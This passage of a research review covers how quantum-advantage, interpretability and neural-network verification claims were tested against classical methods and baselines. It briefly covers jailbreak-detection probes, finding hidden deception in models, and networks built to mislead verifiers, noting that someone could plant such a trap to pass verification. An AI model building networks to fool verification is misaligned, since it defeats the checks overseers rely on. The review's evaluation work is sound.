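Gharibyan and colleagues had measured how long several general-purpose simulators took on small circuits. The simulators could handle circuits with up to about 700 two-qubit operations within ten hours. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to the results and extended it to 2,000 operations. For one simulator, this gave about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. They called that figure a rough estimate because exponential growth in that simulator's run times was visible only above about 550 operations.

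Better data wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that timing one method doesn't show how fast another could be. Suppose someone adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time and times it. They can predict quite accurately that reaching 10¹⁸ would take 32 years at a billion additions a second. But the sum is n(n + 1)/2, which takes three steps to calculate. A lower bound has to cover every possible method, as in the proof that no classical algorithm with sampling access can close the fourth-power gap for dense linear systems. The general-purpose simulators made no use of the mirrored block, so their running times couldn't show how fast a program that did use it would be.

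Gharibyan and colleagues called their advantage heuristic, said that a better classical method might exist, and published the circuits as a challenge. Less than four months later, classical computers had overtaken the quantum ones. By comparison, more than two years passed between Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm and Tang's classical one.

The challenge was quick partly because it required little preparation. Anyone could download the exact circuit that BlueQubit had run, whereas Bowles and colleagues had to program 12 models themselves before testing them. Because the answer was known, each attempt could also be checked immediately, without an argument about whether the result was accurate enough. IBM's researchers had a motive too, since their company competes with Quantinuum, though the new methods also beat IBM's own machines. Nobody had a comparable reason to look for a faster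 classical recommendation algorithm in 2016.

### IBM's claims of July 2026

In July 2026 IBM and its partners announced three more demonstrations of quantum advantage. Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* reports that IBM's Abhinav Kandala expected classical challenges to continue. None of the three problems had a hidden answer like a peaked circuit's, so each team had to find another way to show that its results were correct.

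The company Qedma, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and BlueQubit studied a magnetic system driven by regular pulses of energy. According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, circuits of up to 74 qubits showed lasting oscillations that two leading classical methods missed. In the hardest cases, the classical methods also disagreed with each other. To support the quantum result, the team corrected for errors in two different ways and repeated part of the experiment on a Quantinuum machine.

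The company Algorithmiq estimated a quantity called the operator Loschmidt echo. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026) defines it as the overlap between a property of a system and the same property after the system has evolved forward and then backward with a small disturbance. A value of 1 means that the disturbance made no difference. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* lists these results:

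| Circuit | Quantum computers | Classical random sampling | Classical tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 two-qubit operations | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.820 to 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 two-qubit operations | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 two-qubit operations | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.87 to 0.95 |

Tensor networks, like the table in the peaked-circuit attack, are a way of compressing quantum states. The methods nearly agree on the smallest circuit but diverge on the larger ones. For the largest circuit, the random sampling took about half an hour on an Apple M1 Max, a laptop chip. Its result was 9% below the quantum one, which took over an hour. None of the entries has an error bound, although entries in this category of the tracker are supposed to have provable ones, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone which method is right.

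Algorithmiq's main evidence is that its quantum results stayed stable when it changed the noise by deliberately adding errors, adjusting the operations and using different processors. If noise had determined the results, they should have changed. But every quantum entry in the table uses the same correction method, so this test could miss an error that the method introduces into all of them. IBM (2026) stated on 30 July that no classical method had reliably solved the whole range of problems in the eight months since the problems appeared on the tracker. This is a real test, but its strength depends on how much effort classical researchers put into solving them.

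Better classical simulation can also shrink a quantum processor's lead without removing it. An IBM processor had taken 166 seconds to simulate the Fermi-Hubbard model, which describes electrons moving on a grid. In August 2026, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) reported classical results that cut the processor's lead to a factor of 36. For a single property of the system, improved classical code took 12 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 1,000 seconds for the best earlier classical result.

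### Two rounds against the Chicago experiment

The third claim, from IBM and the University of Chicago, had the strongest validation. The team started with a circuit made only of Clifford operations, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. They added qubits that detect errors and kept only the runs in which no error showed up. Because the circuit was easy to simulate, they could measure its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect quantum state and 0 for a completely wrong one. They then made the circuit hard to simulate by inserting 468 T gates, which are not Clifford operations. They placed these only where they wouldn't disturb the error checks, so the fidelity guarantee for the easy circuit carried over to the hard one. With 70 qubits, the team obtained 2,051 samples in 16 minutes and a fidelity of at least 0.284.

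The first answer came in August, in Manabe, Gu and Pan's *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026). They calculated the exact probability of every published sample in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, and estimated that producing samples of similar quality would take about 11 minutes on the same machines.

A program that follows the circuit through time needs to store about 2⁷⁰ numbers, one for every possible string. Manabe and colleagues' program instead moves along the line of qubits from one end to the other. Each pair of neighbors interacts in only 35 of the circuit's 70 layers, and each interaction doubles the amount of information that crosses from one qubit to the next. The program therefore never stores a table of more than 2³⁵ numbers, which fits in the memory of eight GPUs. Adding more T gates doesn't make the table larger, because each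 acts on a single qubit.

The probabilities were consistent with the fidelity the Chicago team had reported. The quantum computer had done what its operators said, but a classical computer could do it too.

The Chicago team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which prevents this shortcut, and ran a new circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates. In November Qiu and colleagues matched that too, using eight GPUs to draw 1,389 samples in 864 seconds with a fidelity of at least 0.908. The quantum computer had taken 870 seconds, with a guaranteed fidelity of 0.349. They also drew samples for an earlier 70-qubit experiment without T gates in 1,265 seconds, faster than the quantum run. The experimenters had estimated that classical methods would need up to 10²⁵ seconds.

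The error checks had made the ring circuit easier to simulate. A T gate can go only where the checks would not detect a certain kind of error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. As a result, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50. Late T gates make classical simulation only slightly harder because they affect only the few operations that follow them. When Qiu and colleagues ignored the checks and moved some of the T gates to the first half, the table their method needs doubled in size with about every two or three gates moved.

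Qiu and colleagues don't think every checkable experiment must have this weakness. Within a week of their result, the Chicago team had posted another circuit, with 35 T gates in its first half. It uses seven check qubits instead of 12, and its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162. The best simulation plan Qiu and colleagues found for it needs a table of 2⁶¹ numbers, more than 100 million times larger than the one they used for the ring circuit. They point out that this figure applies only to their own method, and that other methods might need a smaller one.

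## Interpretability claims tested against simple and random baselines, 2018 to 2026

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internals, meaning its weights and activations. Its claims are hard to check because nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare them with. A neural network has no equivalent of the hidden string in BlueQubit's peaked circuits, which could confirm an answer immediately. Researchers have therefore tested a method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing, where the method should fail, or by comparing it with a much simpler method on a task that both can do.

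### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each individual pixel would change the score for a label such as "bird". People often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird looked right.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew its saliency maps. A map that stays the same can't show anything the network learned. Maps from the gradient and GradCAM methods changed a great deal. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector,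 a program that finds outlines in an image without using a network.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, another popular method. The bird was still visible after they randomized many layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone looking only at the brightness of the pixels would have missed this change.

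The test has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version that uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the right object and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. So failing the test on one dataset doesn't show that a method is useless everywhere. The 2018 result still showed that a convincing picture is poor evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

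### Searching for what a model knows

A language model can write something false even if its activations contain the correct answer, for example when it repeats a common misconception. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find the answer in the activations without using examples labeled true or false. CCS trains a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

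The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations. It then rescales the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimizes the sum of this loss over all the questions:

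[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of the outputs is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS relies on the assumption that a model's knowledge has this consistency and that few other things in its activations do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has the same consistency. One such property is having an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals" has 14 letters, so a probe for this property outputs 1 for the first text and 0 for the second. The outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero,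 so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for any other way of sorting the questions into two groups. A thousand questions can be sorted in about 10³⁰¹ ways, and the loss doesn't distinguish the true one from the others.

This proof is about which probes the loss allows. Training might still find the right one, for example because a linear probe can't detect properties that the activations don't encode linearly. Farquhar and colleagues at Google therefore ran experiments too. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

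They also tried a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and almost half of the probes learned to predict her opinion on the texts where it mattered. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

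Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) gave similar results to CCS, although it has no term for consistency. Farquhar and colleagues cite an outside calculation that PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Most of CCS's performance therefore came from the paired texts, and the new loss added little.

CCS failed because it assumes that truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts. Its good scores on the original prompts were real, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't easily check whether the assumption holds. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that later unsupervised methods will have similar trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is imitating.

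### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, with many more concepts than neurons and only a few concepts in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by a learned direction and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂ of the original. The standard loss is

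‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training favors short descriptions. Some newer designs limit the number of nonzero entries directly.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ with two directions and 5λ with one, so training favors using one. But the network may have been using two concepts at once, in which case the autoencoder has merged them into one. The loss has no term for what the network computes or what a direction means.

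Real autoencoders are far larger. One for the small model Gemma-2-2B turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 entries, called latents, with perhaps 160 active at a time. Researchers usually score a latent's interpretability automatically. One language model writes a short description of the latent based on texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it.

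*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made the early claim in its title. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called sparse autoencoders "an effective technique" for discovering interpretable features without supervision. There was also some evidence of practical use. In an early experiment at Google DeepMind, a single latent for anger worked better than an existing method at making a model's text angry, although the results for weddings were mixed. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then published a large set of trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024), which made the method much easier for outsiders to test.

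### Against linear probes

If an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on a few of its latents should need little data and ignore irrelevant details. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. It compared classifiers trained on latents with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, and tuned each of the five with ten settings.

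For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. The autoencoder probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test result. Including them also didn't help when training data were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, they compared the autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, which did better on average.

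One latent shows how such a probe can fail. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the texts, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent's description was accurate for English text but didn't indicate that it would fail in French.

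Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. The Anthropic probes used the highest value of each latent across all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, while most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used only the last token. The share of tasks on which autoencoder probes did better depended heavily on which tokens each type of probe used.

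| Autoencoder probe reads | Baseline reads | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest values over all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| whichever works better | last token, or all tokens with learned weights | 8.7% |

In the second row, the autoencoder receives more of the text than the method it is compared with. Tang had objected to the same kind of imbalance in comparisons where only the quantum computer received ready-made states.

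Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single autoencoder latent didn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

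The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation x̂ instead of the real activations. The AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new data, so the autoencoder had lost information that the probe needed. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, so the two weren't independent. But they had also helped develop the autoencoders, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

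### Against a written instruction

Researchers also use latents to steer a model, by increasing a latent's activation while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma models toward hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for detecting the same concepts in text. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

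| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent with its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
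| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Like the other supervised methods, it used 144 labeled examples per concept. The autoencoder's latents were at first matched to concepts using only their automatic descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the same labeled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the autoencoder's AUC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the original gap came from poor descriptions or poor matching rather than the latents themselves. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so a method can score about this high on the test without capturing much of a concept's meaning.

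Better matching didn't improve steering, where a written instruction scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. The linear probe was among the best at detection but steered even worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it when used for steering.

The steering result has since improved. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) labeled latents by matching them with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. On several of the forums they used, these latents scored about as well at steering as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as a written instruction. They argue that Wu and colleagues had underestimated autoencoders.

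The match with LoRA is less certain because the two scores are for different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good latent, while LoRA's score came from Wu and colleagues' list. Written instructions also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts, which suggests that these were easier. The result still shows that well-chosen latents can steer much better than the 2025 scores implied, though users may not get the same benefit for concepts outside the selected set.

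### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights also works for autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. Latents from the random copies often had interpretability scores close to those from the trained models. The difference was clearer in small models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

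A random network can still produce describable latents because it treats a word the same way each time it appears. A latent that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters by running a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random representation, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

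They also found a difference that the scores did not show. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents at every depth responded to one or a few specific tokens. Autoencoders therefore seem to pick up something that the model learned in training, but the average interpretability score is not a good way to measure it.

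### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data in which each list of 100 activations was a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

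When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions (one design found 3). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in real text are, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

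Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with three restricted versions on real activations. One kept the decoder's random starting directions throughout training, and another kept the encoder's. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start. The table gives results for one design on Gemma-2-2B. Chance level for probing with one latent is 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

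| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the table comes that close on both tasks. Across the designs and models in the statistical comparison, the trained autoencoder was significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 cases and at editing in 20 of 30. Each version had only three training runs, too few to show that the versions are equal in the remaining cases.

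Some of the baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing uses only the encoder, so the baseline with a random decoder is still tested with a trained encoder. The baseline with a random encoder is a stricter comparison. It scores 0.64, which is 0.14 above chance, while the trained autoencoder scores 0.72, which is 0.22 above chance.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom too. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction among 2,304 activations is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, with a typical cosine of 0.02. A turn of 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6, so the decoder can learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with the concept, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score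 from 0.73 to 0.68. These drops are small for such a tight limit, which supports the main argument that high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

### Noisy benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and found that two shouldn't be used. One checks whether removing certain latents damages a classifier for one category, such as a profession, more than classifiers for related categories. The other checks whether removing latents can rid a classifier of a bias, such as treating all doctors as men. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as the autoencoder was trained, which would mean that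 an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

Chanin also repeated the tests on an unchanged autoencoder with different random seeds. For the usual version of probing with one latent, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their best random one is only 0.03. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a test this coarse is a poor way to show whether training helps.

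The noise matters even more when researchers compare similar designs, which is how they choose improvements. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The most reliable measure in the audit was a form of probing based on 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose study had found little use for autoencoders.

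### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that most of these tests start from a known concept. If someone already has labeled examples of harmful requests, a linear probe is the natural tool. An autoencoder needs no labels and produces thousands of candidate concepts, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in their comparison require the concepts to be specified in advance.

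Most of the evidence for this reply comes from mistakes in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without recognizing harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result.

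Kantamneni and colleagues reported two similar findings. One latent that distinguished human text from AI text responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a period. Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a well-known test of grammar. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the majority much more often than a standard linear probe did.

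They then showed that a linear probe could have led to the same discoveries. When they ran the probe for AI writing on millions of tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation. The grammar probe also picked out sentences whose labels were wrong. This weakens the case for autoencoders, but it is easier to find a problem with a simple tool when another tool has already found it. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand, although they think they might have found such problems with more time. A fair comparison would give two groups, one with each tool, the same number of hours to find a problem that neither group knew about.

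An autoencoder also has the practical advantage of splitting a task into many parts that a person can inspect separately, often with descriptions already available online, whereas a linear probe gives one direction for the whole task. Even a latent that doesn't match anything the network uses can suggest a problem worth checking in the data. In the cases above, however, the autoencoders revealed facts about datasets. Finding an unknown goal or a hidden form of deception inside a model is harder. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, autoencoders mostly found common directions and missed rare ones, and a concept that nobody has thought of may well be rare.

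Smith and colleagues still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring strange behavior in models and keep them as one tool among several. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues also think it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions, but they say this is different from believing that current autoencoders work well.

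## Verification claims and what they assume, 2017 to 2026

Formal verification tries to prove that a neural network's output has an exact property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. This is a narrower goal than explaining the network. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier, and the property is called the specification.

Many specifications in this field concern small changes to an input. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write one out for a network that gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. For an image x₀ with the correct label y, the verifier must prove that

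f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0

for every other label i and every image x in which each color value differs by at most ε from its value in x₀. In other words, no input within distance ε changes the label. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values. If each one can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, so a verifier has to deal with them all at once.

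### Passing bounds through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value each unit can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂). This operation, known as ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The score for "cat" is 2h and the score for "dog" is h + 1. For the input (2, 1), h is 3, so "cat" scores higher, 6 to 4.

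| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| x₂ | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 4 |
| Score for "cat" | 5 to 7 | 4 to 8 |
| Score for "dog" | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Smallest lead of "cat", from the bounds | 0.5 | −1 |
| Smallest lead of "cat", in reality | 1.5 | 1 |

For ε = 0.25, the lowest score for "cat" is above the highest score for "dog", which proves the specification. For ε = 0.5, the two ranges overlap and the proof fails, even though "cat" still scores higher than "dog" for every allowed input.

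The bounds are valid, since no allowed input produces a value outside them. But they are loose, because the method treats the two scores as independent. The lead of −1 combines a "cat" score that requires h = 2 with a "dog" score that requires h = 4, and h can't be both at once. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean the specification is false, and in a deep network the looseness can build up from layer to layer.

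The best verifiers pass linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Here they would subtract the scores first, which gives 2h − (h + 1) = h − 1, then use the range of h to find the true smallest lead of 1. The result is exact only because x₁ + x₂ is never negative in the example, so the ReLU changes nothing. If the sum could have either sign, a verifier could split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰, but good bounds usually settle large groups of cases together.

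### How large the networks are

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems. The table shows how many problems the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled with a proof or a counterexample in four of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
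| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |

Verifiers have become much faster. The aircraft problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved every one within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

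Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are the smallest image classifiers in the table, but their design, which language models also use, contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The largest language model in Heap and colleagues' test of autoencoders had 6.9 billion weights, about 90,000 times as many as these transformers. Each of the 18 proofs for the 138-million-weight network covers only small changes to a single image.

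Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each color value, labels 84% of a standard set of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove the specification for 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labels 57% correctly, and a verifier can prove the specification for 35%.

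Some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. In one benchmark, a language model converts each user's question into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 weights decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. To build a specification, the benchmark's designers reworded a question in many ways, converted each version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

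The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a user's phrasing of the question can fall outside the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. Verifiers found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 specifications, including some for a second task about medical questions, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that a real user might never be able to produce.

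### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it claims to have proved is true. Interval bounds are sound in theory, but the program that calculates them can have bugs. The competition usually has no answer key to catch such mistakes. If two verifiers disagree, the organizers run the proposed counterexample through the network to check it. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points.

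In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver it used. In 2026 another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and the other verifiers fewer. Nobody has shown that ACT's proofs are wrong, and it may have a better method. But the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

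Zhou and colleagues built a better test by planting counterexamples in the networks. They chose a random point within distance ε of an input and trained the network to mislabel that point by a small margin while labeling the surrounding points correctly. The small margin makes the point harder to find with the quick search that verifiers usually run first, which follows the slope of the scores toward likely errors. The team planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every specification was false. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which some members of the team had helped develop.

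The 2026 competition included a version of this test with 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45, proved 14 and got one wrong, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark, so they knew what kind of trap to expect. Ladner and colleagues award ten points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, which can be either an invalid counterexample or a false proof.

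Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave no incorrect answers in the main track and came second overall. Its results on about 3,100 solved problems are good evidence that it is correct, but nobody has proved it.

A proof about exact arithmetic may also not hold for the network that people run, because computers round numbers and the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, starting with 10¹⁶, adding 1 and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting 10¹⁶ first and then adding 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of these operations, and misled every verifier they tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trap, but someone who wants a network to pass verification could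 add one.

Earlier competitions allowed for small rounding differences by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the specification. As a result, one verifier could prove a property and another could refute it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to be strictly within the allowed range, and the organizers calculate the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another verifier's proof.

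### Bugs in proved software

Verification of ordinary software is much older, and it shows where errors remain after a proof succeeds. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The copies have to stay consistent even when computers crash or messages get lost, which is hard to program. Each system came with a machine-checked proof, meaning that a program had confirmed every step.

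| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | The server erases its old backup before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash loses data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tool accepts incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checks a condition that is always true |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

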